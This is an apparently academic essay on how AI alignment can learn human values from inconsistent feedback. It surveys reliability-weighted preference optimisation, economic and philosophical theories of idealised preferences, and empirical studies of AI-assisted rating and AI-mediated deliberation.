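Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It normally treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a method that treats the two votes differently.

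The method assumes that each comparison has a hidden "true preference", which is A, B or a tie. It estimates how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is A, B or a tie, uses these rates to improve its guesses about the truth, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A rater's reliability is how often they match the inferred truth, averaged over the three cases. The method drops the comparisons that it infers to be ties. For the rest, it calculates the share of votes for A, P, counting reliable raters for more, and measures how strongly the raters agree:

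s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

A unanimous vote gives s = 1, while a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters gives about 0.03. Another formula, ½(tanh(s) + 1), turns these into training weights of about 0.88 and 0.51, so a contested comparison that isn't a tie counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, using two small language models and three training methods. With DPO on one of the datasets, MultiPref, the method raised the share of difficult questions on which a Llama model beat an older GPT-4 model from 43.7% to 46.6%. It lowered the share for a Qwen model from 78.2% to 77.1%, though most of the other comparisons showed gains. Removing only the reliability estimates reduced the Llama figure to 42.5%, lower than with ordinary DPO, while removing only the weights reduced it to 45.4%, so most of the improvement came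 from inferring the answers and dropping the ties. *RE-PO* (2025), which also estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 raters, reports similar gains.

These win rates measure how good the model's answers look to a judge, not whether the method has preserved what the raters value. It may not have, because it can treat a steady disagreement as a nearly unanimous vote. Suppose four raters always prefer gentle replies and a fifth always prefers blunt ones. With equal reliabilities, the 4–1 split gives s = 0.28. But the fifth rater never matches the inferred truth, so their reliability falls towards zero and s rises towards 1.

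Huang and colleagues write that the hidden preference isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. But the calculation still counts each departure from it as a rater's error, while Zhang and colleagues traced most diverging preferences to taste and ambiguous prompts. The inferred ties remove some of these cases. Ties made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under a method that treats all raters equally. Treating these cases as ties stops the model from learning a false consensus, but it also means the model learns nothing from many of the questions on which people differ.

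It is also unclear how much the gains depend on measuring each rater's reliability. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first answers in the lists as one rater's, all the second answers as another's, and so on. The method still did better than ordinary training in most of the tests.

A developer can avoid penalising minorities by comparing each rater's answers with that rater's other answers. *Annotator Reliability Through In-Context Learning* scores raters by this self-consistency, so someone with unusual but steady views keeps their influence. A rater might lose influence by calling one attack on an ethnic group highly offensive and a harsher attack on the same group inoffensive. Like keeping only stable answers, though, this method penalises people who have changed their minds for good reasons.

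### Ranking only what people never reverse

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to make this judgement without inferring what anyone really wants. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice, such as the time of day, the order of a menu and the wording of a question. Their rule ranks A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the conditions.

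Suppose somebody always chooses among four desserts by a ranking that depends on the time of day. From best to worst, the morning order is fruit, yoghurt, cake, ice cream, and the evening order is cake, ice cream, fruit, yoghurt. Fruit beats yoghurt and cake beats ice cream at both times, so the rule ranks those two pairs. The other four pairs reverse, so the rule leaves them unranked. An assistant could safely replace yoghurt with fruit, but would have no guidance on whether to buy fruit or cake.

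Bernheim and Rangel show that such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling the person's choices. The rule doesn't have to separate a planner from a reward, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule it out. But adding another condition can only remove rankings. If a menu that lists yoghurt first leads the person to choose it over fruit, only one ranked pair is left.

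Random slips cause the same problem. The person who eats cake on eight evenings out of ten chooses fruit on the other two, so the rule couldn't rank cake above fruit even without the morning remarks. With enough choices, almost every pair of options will include at least one slip. A developer would still have to identify which choices were mistakes and exclude them before applying the rule.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow "pruning", which means leaving out choices that seem to be a bad guide to a person's welfare. The assistant can rank all six pairs if it ignores either the evening choices, which puts fruit first, or the morning choices, which puts cake first. Bernheim and Rangel describe this same dispute, in which some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others would trust the later one because people only appreciate a pleasure properly when it is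 in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the pattern of choices can't settle which one to trust.

Someone must also decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a detail would still mean the same if another person made the choice. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option, while the time when the buyer decides would not, so it is an ancillary condition. They admit that some cases are less clear and that analysts may draw the line differently.

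### The rational agent inside the person

The temptation model and the hidden true preference both assume that a consistent set of preferences lies beneath people's inconsistent choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise economists for this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). An economist who "purifies" preferences treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. Infante and colleagues object that this imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell has habits and limited attention, but nobody explains how the agent inside thinks or why its preferences would be consistent.

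One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students said how much money they would accept instead of a mug, and others received a mug and said how much they would sell it for. The median was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second, although students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether the student already has the mug. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high, and students may not have a true price that is independent of whether they already have the mug.

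In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, over something healthy, such as an apple, if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier. The time of the choice was no reason to want a different snack the following week. Again, the experiment doesn't show whether choosing the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

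Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If energy companies sell exactly the same product and a customer picks a more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, it is reasonable to call that a mistake. The tariffs can be ranked by price, and that ranking doesn't depend on how the customer sees them. The missed security hole is similar, since anyone can check whether it is there. Cake and fruit have no such ranking, so a system that calls the evening choices mistakes is relying on somebody's view of how the person should live.

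The objection is strongest against methods that claim to discover a person's true preferences. It is weaker against a developer who admits to choosing a standard, for example that choices people make when calm count for more than choices they make when hungry. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in roughly this way, arguing that economists don't need an inner agent if they understand rationality as structural (a person's attitudes fit together) rather than as a process of reasoning inside the person.

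But this standard shows only that some of the attitudes have to change. A student could become consistent by pricing the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12. The cake eater could do so by eating fruit every evening, or by eating cake and no longer saying in the morning that they want fruit.

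## Whether better reflection leads to one answer

One way to decide between cake and fruit is to ask which the cake eater would settle on if they knew more and thought harder. Many philosophers hold that the answer determines what is good for the person. Defining a person's values by what they would want under better conditions is called idealisation. It gives the judgement-first route a target, but critics object that there are many kinds of better conditions, which can lead the same person to want different things.

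### Why people's present wants are not enough

People can want things that are bad for them because they are misinformed, so the simplest theory, that whatever people want is good for them, fails. For example, somebody might want to drink from a glass of bleach that they think is water. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People regret choices like these, and often say afterwards that they didn't really want what they got.

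Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 trace the usual remedy to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered identifying a person's good with what they would want if they foresaw all the consequences. Richard Brandt's later version is based on the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) uses the example of an uneducated labourer to explain why Peter Railton changed the question slightly. A fully informed version of the labourer would have learned mathematics and might love proving theorems, but that doesn't make theorems good for the labourer. Railton therefore treats the informed version as an adviser and asks what it would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's actual situation.

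David Enoch doubts that such theories have any good reason to idealise. People replace a watch's battery because the watch might otherwise show the wrong time. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and a new battery would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if people's attitudes are what make things good for them, it is unclear what improving those attitudes would correct.

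Sobel replies that people can be wrong about what an option is like. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will first clear the taste of toothpaste from that person's mouth, without having any view on which flavour the person should prefer. For Sobel, a desire based on a false picture of something is not fully a desire for that thing.

This is a good answer, but it only justifies giving people more accurate information, such as telling a rater about a security hole in a program. It doesn't obviously justify making the rater calmer, kinder or more consistent, which is also a goal of many plans for improving judgement.

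In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wanted both kinds of improvement. He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were, wherever those improved wishes agreed. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky takes Fred to want box B.

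Fred also plans to kill Steve, supposedly to stop Steve hurting people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky excludes the murder from what Fred wants because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. Fred needed only a fact to change his mind about the boxes, but excluding the murder means treating his moral belief as more truly his own than his hatred.

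### Whether an adviser could know enough

David Velleman argues against Brandt that the same facts can be presented in many ways, and that what people want after learning them can depend on the presentation. If no presentation is the correct one, there may be no single answer to what an informed person would want.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) uses a case to explain why idealisation is attractive, but the case also shows the problem. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. If he vividly imagined the lives that the money could save through a malaria charity, he would donate it. But he could also vividly imagine thirty years of playing the piano, and might then buy it.

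The best reply to Velleman is to give the person every presentation of the facts. That works when one presentation plainly includes everything that matters in the others, as the version with the money added up did for Tversky and Kahneman's bets. It didn't work for their disease problem, where people who had read both versions still felt torn. A defender of idealisation could accept being torn as the informed answer, but then more information has not produced a decision.

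Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that one adviser can't always know everything needed to compare two lives fairly. The adviser must know what each life is like from the inside, but living one can make it impossible to experience the other as someone new to it would. Sobel's example is that someone who has had many kisses can't find out what another one would have been like as their first. Sobel lists Velleman, Rosati and Don Loeb among the critics who doubted that anyone could know all their options this fully, and accepts that it would damage full-information theories if nobody could.

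Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains why comparing lives is harder than comparing ice cream flavours. Somebody can taste liquorice and then peach without becoming a different person, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" each require, and produce, a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might be so changeable that they had no character on which to base a preference.

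Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life in turn, forget it, and remember them all at the end, but thought that the returning memories might distort the adviser's judgement or drive them mad. Muehlhauser and crazy88 instead suggest a parliament, in which an AI would simulate many versions of the person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and have them vote and trade with one another.

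This parliament doesn't require any one member to have incompatible experiences, but no member can compare all the lives, and the result depends on who gets a seat. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". One commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts between versions of one person when few people accept one as the final way to weigh the interests of different people.

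A better reply is that the adviser doesn't need complete knowledge. Norlin notes that Rosati shows only that a perfect adviser is very hard to imagine, and that her arguments don't affect theories that require no more knowledge than the person is capable of having. Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that Yudkowsky's proposal is a way to find out roughly what people value, not a definition of value.

For most decisions, a rough estimate of what a person would choose if well informed is enough. A patient choosing between two operations can learn a lot from people who have had each one, even if nobody has had both. This argument is less convincing when several well-informed versions of the patient would disagree, because there may be no single answer to estimate.

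### Why listen to the improved self

Even if one version of a person did know enough to advise them, Rosati argues that the actual person might have no reason to listen. On her view, a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, but an adviser who understands much more may also care about different things. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, and so may want the person to stop. If the actual person lacks empathy, the adviser's wish may move them no more than an imaginary self's love of chocolate moves somebody who hates it.

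Sobel replies that people often accept this kind of advice. Visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, for example, and don't find the resulting desires alien. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting people's ideals about who they want to be among their existing motivations. If the blunt friend wants to be a good friend, the adviser can appeal to that wish. These replies work when the advice connects with something the person already cares about or would enjoy, but they give the adviser no authority over the person when it doesn't.

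The adviser's new wishes may also be reasonable but optional. In one of Shemmer's examples, the informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts allow but don't require, and wants the actual self to convert too. The actual self can reasonably refuse. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which the theory was supposed to define. Sobel had a related worry that an adviser used to a near-perfect life might decide the actual person would be better off dead.

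Carlsmith gives the extreme example of "galaxy Joe", a version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons no present human could understand. Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe says this would be a ridiculous mistake, and Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone mad.

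Yudkowsky proposes giving improved selves less authority the more distant they are from the actual person. He measures distance by how hard it would be to explain the new wish to the person now. Under this proposal, it is easier for distant selves to warn people away from something they would regret than to direct them towards something they don't understand. For example, suppose very distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them.

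That seems right, and it allows a modest judgement-first route. Raters who spend an afternoon discussing a question can usually explain why they changed their minds in terms that would have made sense to them beforehand. The route is much harder to defend when it relies on what people would say with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time, as Irving and Askell's version does.

### Who decides what counts as an improvement

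Carlsmith's main argument concerns how to choose the procedure that improves people. If a robot's goal were written in one part of its program, its designers could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal stayed the same. People have no such part, and if their values simply are whatever the improvement procedure produces, nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserved those values.

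One option is to choose a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, such as giving people full information. But informed people still have to settle conflicts between their wishes, and more facts won't necessarily help. Other improvements can require opposite changes in different cases. Denny needs to be more emotionally engaged to choose the charity. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Ernesto, needs to be less emotionally engaged to cut off his hand and escape from under a boulder. Deciding when people should be calm therefore already involves a judgement about values.

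People reach reflective equilibrium, which Irving and Askell also aim for, by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. This leaves open how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Carlsmith considers borrowing standards from fields like physics, where simple theories are often true, but it isn't clear why simplicity should matter for values if there is no independent truth about them.

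Another option is to let people's actual attitudes choose the procedure for reflection, but those attitudes may conflict too. Someone may trust long discussion on some days and their gut on others. This option also gives special status to people's desires about their own desires. If Harriet takes sadistic pleasure in the idea of a co-worker failing but wishes she didn't, both desires are hers, and Carlsmith asks why the wish should automatically win. People can also be wrong about procedures. Someone who learns that their favourite method would make them give up something they cherish may reasonably distrust the method.

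The remaining option is to use the procedure that an improved self would choose, but this is circular unless something else determines how to improve that self. Many bad procedures would pass a test that only required the improved self to approve of them afterwards, since a brainwashed person may be delighted with the brainwashing.

The best reply is that this might not matter much, because different reasonable procedures may lead to similar answers and most useful concepts have vague edges. Carlsmith thinks few of anyone's improved selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so agreement among those selves could still guide the actual person. This reply rules out absurd answers. It settles real moral disagreements only to the extent that people converge, and nobody can establish how much they do by argument alone.

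Yudkowsky accepts that reflection may not lead to one answer. Where a person's future wishes are unpredictable or contradict each other, he says the AI should leave options open instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want to avoid extinction but want different pizza toppings. The AI should prevent extinction and not interfere with their choice of toppings. This is close to Steiner's advice to be cautious where reasonable models of a person conflict.

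How much agreement remains may depend on how far the AI extrapolates people's wishes. In a discussion of *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, one participant argued that the more one extrapolates these wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere. Another suggested finding the wishes people share now and extrapolating only from those.

### Reading the same arguments in a different order

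As part of an objection to Bridgers and colleagues, Steiner argued that people's conclusions change with what they read and how someone presents the arguments. The team's next reply didn't answer this point.

A small example shows how the order of reading could matter even to a careful person. It uses three claims adapted from one of Carlsmith's cases, with a reader's confidence in each on a scale from 0 to 10:

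- People must save a drowning child even if it ruins an expensive suit (9).
- People may buy an expensive suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child (5).
- There is no moral difference between the two cases (5).

The claims can't all be true. After each new text, the reader gives up the claim they are least confident in. Giving up a claim also lowers their confidence in it by 3 points, because they start to see it as an old bias.

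Suppose the reader starts with an essay arguing that distance makes no moral difference. This raises the third claim to 7, so the reader gives up the second, which falls to 2. A book about people's right to live their own lives then raises the second claim to 4, which isn't enough for the reader to accept it again. The reader concludes that they should donate.

If they start with the book, the second claim rises to 7 and the third falls to 2. The essay then raises the third only to 4, and the reader concludes that they may buy the suit. In both cases the reader has read the same texts and followed the same rule. Rereading the texts in turn won't change the result, because each round adds 2 points to both sides.

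Without the 3-point drop, both claims would end at 7 whatever the order. There is some reason to think that real people show a similar effect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes research in which people who chose between options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Those studies were about choices between options, though, not about moral principles.

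In the example, reading everything before deciding leaves the two claims tied, so the reader avoids an arbitrary answer but still has none. Nobody can do this in practice, because there is too much to read and people often need to accept one argument before they can understand the next.

A developer could instead give several groups the same material in different orders. If the groups reached the same conclusion, the order probably didn't cause it. If their conclusions differed, the developer would at least know that none of the groups had simply become "more accurate". This check is useful, but it tests only the orders and texts that the developer thought to include.

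Some texts are hard to classify as either information or manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists but contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who knows this and is deciding whether to read it may think the novel would brainwash them, but after reading it they would think it had enlightened them.

### Whether snap judgements deserve any weight

Steiner also suggested that snap judgements might be an important part of being human. This could mean that they are often good evidence about what matters, or that people value reacting in certain ways for its own sake. For example, a mother who pulls her own child from a river before a stranger's, without stopping to compare them, may think that not comparing is part of loving her child.

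Evolutionary debunking arguments give one reason to distrust quick judgements. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain them with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection shaped human values in a similar way, by favouring values that helped people reproduce, whether or not those values were morally right.

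Some debunkers apply this argument only to particular values, such as the desire for retribution, favouring one's own species, or self-interest. Others apply it to all of morality. If they are right, a rater who instantly wants a thief to suffer may be reporting a reaction that evolved for reasons unrelated to whether the thief deserves it.

Defenders of intuition object that the argument may also discredit many other beliefs, including values that people reach by careful thought, since that thinking is done with evolved brains too. Dale and Saad add that when an argument challenges a very large share of someone's beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up the beliefs. Both replies are stronger against arguments that challenge all of morality than against one that challenges only retribution.

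Whether the origins of snap judgements count against them also depends on what the judgements are supposed to track. Learning where table manners came from doesn't show that they are mistaken, because people's attitudes determine what is polite. If attitudes also determine what is good for a person, evolution could have shaped those attitudes without causing error. Dale and Saad note that some debunking arguments don't assume an independent moral truth, so this reply doesn't answer all of them.

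But it does create a problem for the judgement-first route. Bridgers and colleagues define human values as values that humans actually hold, so an evolutionary origin can't by itself make a value mistaken. The origin matters if the person cares about it, like Carlsmith's Betty, who would give up her passion for a cause if she realised it came from wanting to impress a friend.

Reflective equilibrium treats intuitions in a more balanced way. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) distinguishes spontaneous moral reactions from considered judgements, which people make with time to reflect and knowledge of the relevant facts. Considered judgements and principles can overturn each other, and both have to fit with wider theories about people and the world, so the result stays open to revision.

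*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), about a model trained to make moral judgements, uses this method to answer critics who thought that contradictory judgements couldn't produce a consistent system. Philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. That is a fair answer, but both conclusions in the suit example are consistent, so we can't choose between them on consistency alone.

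The method also filters out some snap judgements before weighing any. One could ask the mother on a calm day whether she is glad to be someone who doesn't stop to compare. If she says yes, she endorses her reaction on reflection. But this test puts her calm answer above her reaction, which is the priority that Steiner questioned. The most a developer can reasonably do is ask for both kinds of answer, without assuming that the slower one always corrects the faster one.

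### Whether robust learning avoids the problem

The robust-learning approach also relies on idealisation. When Steiner's procedure uses a smoker's meta-preferences to discount their craving, it gives one desire authority over another, as the idealisers do with Harriet. Carlsmith's question about why such wishes should take priority applies here too.

Steiner accepts that different reasonable starting points may lead to different values. That makes the procedure less vulnerable to Carlsmith's argument, but it doesn't justify whichever starting point the designers choose.

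Relying on people's present attitudes also risks preserving their prejudices. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligent AI and tell it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Today's values may contain errors that will seem just as obvious later. Dale and Saad similarly warn that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They think it may be fine for a personal assistant to follow its user's preferences if it can affect only that user, but a system that could shape the whole future should not follow any one person's preferences.

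Steiner's method weights preferences by how much behaviour they predict, so it could give a consistent prejudice a particularly high weight. Suppose a landlord rejects applicants from one ethnic group in every city and every kind of market. A dislike of that group would predict the landlord's decisions very well, so the system would weight it heavily unless something else reduced the weight.

If the landlord also wants to be fair, that meta-preference counts against the prejudice. If the landlord rejects these applicants only because of a false belief that they pay late, a system that separates beliefs from values can correct the belief. The objection that learning from people preserves their prejudices is therefore stronger against systems that only copy people's answers than against the procedure Steiner has in mind.

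A landlord who knows all the facts, dislikes the group and is content to dislike it may not change, however much they reflect. Carlsmith accepts that, on the idealisation view, some perfectly consistent people could pursue terrible things without being mistaken by their own standards. Preventing discrimination would then require giving weight to other people's interests, whatever the landlord would conclude on reflection.

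Arbital responds to the example of the Greeks by specifying which kinds of change count as progress, such as learning new facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better. Predicting what people will think in a thousand years wouldn't work, because by then they might have accidentally altered their brains and be blissfully content with anything. This is a good reason not to freeze today's values, but it again raises the question of who decides which changes count.

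### Judging how values change

Kanwal and Tran think looking for a fixed set of preferences is a mistake. They describe preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to a person's identity and broad values. All of these change over a lifetime, and people form them partly by interacting with other people, tools and institutions. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose judging an AI system by how it influences changes in people's preferences, not by whether it satisfies the preferences they have at one moment.

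They want these changes to be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection, and to give people more control over their lives. Developers wouldn't have to know where a person's values should end up. In the suit example, both readers could have gone through a fair process even though they reached opposite conclusions.

The approach also addresses unjust influences on what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes people's preferences about things like work, care and obedience, so nobody should take these preferences at face value. Some influence is unavoidable, and societies already try to shape some preferences, for example by teaching children to be fair or discouraging smoking.

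But a process needs justifying too. Reflective endorsement is a weak test if the process produced the person giving the endorsement, as it did the novel's newly converted egoist. Asking for consent beforehand would also help, though people can't always understand a change before they go through it.

Telling manipulation from legitimate influence is also difficult. Carlsmith considers testing whether a method would have worked whatever its message. A speaker who could persuade someone of anything is a suspicious source of new values. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, so the test would flag that attachment too, though few would call it brainwashing. The test would also miss the novel if the novel worked only because of its content.

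Developers can still check some parts of a process without agreeing on where it should lead. They can check whether an assistant deceived the person, presented the strongest opposing argument, and let the person stop or go back. An assistant could meet all of these conditions and still have to choose whether to show the reader the essay or the book first.

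## What assistance and deliberation do to human judgement

An AI assistant can improve people's judgement, or it can lead them to repeat its conclusions. On questions with known answers, researchers can tell which has happened by looking separately at the cases where the assistant is wrong. People whose judgement has improved should still catch many of its mistakes.

### Checking facts with an AI assistant

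Jain and colleagues tested this on their 1,918 AI-written sentences, treating trained fact-checkers' labels as correct. Their AI rater was built from the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Replacing its verdicts with human ones on the 280 sentences where it was least confident raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, because people judged 71.3% of those sentences correctly and the AI only 60.5%. The team chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

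The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people on sentences where it was less accurate than they were. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, judged 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group had no help from the AI and was right 67.3% of the time. The other nine each saw a different selection from the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Only the group that saw just the search results and quotations did clearly better, at 73.3%.

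Showing people more of the AI's output made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When it was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts along with search results and quotations were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. They over-relied on the AI even though the instructions warned that it could be mistaken, and offering a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy didn't reduce this. People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, slightly above the 61.5% for people working alone.

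A simple debate, which showed raters one AI argument for each verdict, avoided over-reliance but didn't raise accuracy, which was 64.9%. It contained about twice as much text as the next longest format, so many raters may have ignored it.

In a further round, 264 people judged the sentences using the search results and quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. That is about 37 more correct sentences than when the AI was combined with unassisted raters. The assistant may not account for all of the improvement, because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part and many had practised.

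A third wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individual raters working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and people who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than people working alone. These results favour training raters over giving them assistants. But some of the practice had been with an assistant, and the people who came back may have been better raters to begin with.

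### When people correct the AI less often

Shi and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026, with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which statements about a culture were true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer to each item. Without assistance, the human answers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

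The two totals are similar, but people and the AI often made different mistakes:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% of items where the human answer would correct the AI the "opportunity", and the 15.5% where it would replace a correct AI answer the "risk". A perfect selector, which always chose the right answer when either the human or the AI had it, would be right 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% of the time.

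No real method is likely to reach 78.0%, because that figure partly reflects luck. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time, but a selector that always picks the correct answer when either person gives it would score 75%. The researchers also kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, to leave people something to correct, so the figures don't show how often people could correct an AI in ordinary use.

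Still, some of the opportunity is clearly not luck. In one set of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that people accepted. People were also more cautious in general, and refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

To assist people, the researchers then had Sonnet offer three possible answers or Gemini 3 Flash divide up the task. Overall human accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those Gemini got wrong. It rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right and by 11.5 points on those Gemini got right.

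People agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. This is a particular problem for value learning, because developers ask people for feedback to learn something the AI doesn't already know.

Hiding which of the three answers Sonnet favoured didn't prevent this. When its favourite was wrong and another of the three was right, raters seldom chose the right one. In the dataset about deceptive messages, only 11% of those who picked one of the three chose the right one. Sonnet's reasons for its favourite may have been more convincing. The divided tasks had a different problem. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of giving their own.

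These comparisons don't prove that assistance caused the changes. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies, and the records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But assisted answers were better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as over-reliance would produce, and Jain and colleagues found the same pattern.

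Choosing between human and AI answers didn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, and human and AI answers. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Jain and colleagues' gain depended on an AI whose confidence predicted well when people would do better, which developers can't count on having.

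### What an answer key leaves out

Both studies needed reference answers, so they provide little evidence about contested values. The closest exception is Attune, one of the eight datasets in the 2026 study. Raters chose between two chatbot replies, and the right answer was the one the person in the original conversation had preferred. On the test items, the human answers matched that preference 46.1% of the time and Sonnet's 53.4%, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

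In one of these items, a person asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the person had watched. The person preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. Both assistants criticised the question about the film as out of place, and all six assisted raters chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor the assistants could see the earlier conversation, which may well have mentioned the film.

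The assistants' criticism was reasonable given what they could see, but it still led people to the wrong answer. The researchers could detect this only because they knew what the person had preferred. There is no such record to check for a question such as whether a chatbot should tell a teenager's parents about a missed medicine, because knowing which reply the teenager preferred wouldn't settle what the chatbot should do.

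### Deliberation without an answer key

Deliberative polls are an older way to improve judgement on questions that have no agreed answer. The political scientist James Fishkin devised them in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The surveys usually include factual questions, so organisers can check whether people learned anything as well as whether they changed their minds.

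Deliberation of this kind takes a long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and others helped to revise the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. The new rules were widely praised, but the process took 20 years. Fishkin argues more generally that it is hard to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful thought.

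Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine" to make deliberation faster, and a round takes about 15 minutes. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The members see the statements that win an election simulated from these predictions, criticise the one they like best, and rank revised versions.

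*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. On the first measure, endorsement, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would outperform professionals.

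Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. Vagueness therefore probably doesn't explain the result, although a system that searches for statements people will endorse might be expected to settle on vague ones.

The researchers also measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other. A group split 3–2 has a gap of 20 points, and a group split 4–1 has a gap of 60. After groups used the machine, the average gap grew by about 8 points, roughly as if one person in every fifth group had joined the majority. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in a separate experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions.

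The mediation may matter more than the AI, though. In a smaller analysis, opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's. In 60% of rounds, participants reported that their view hadn't changed.

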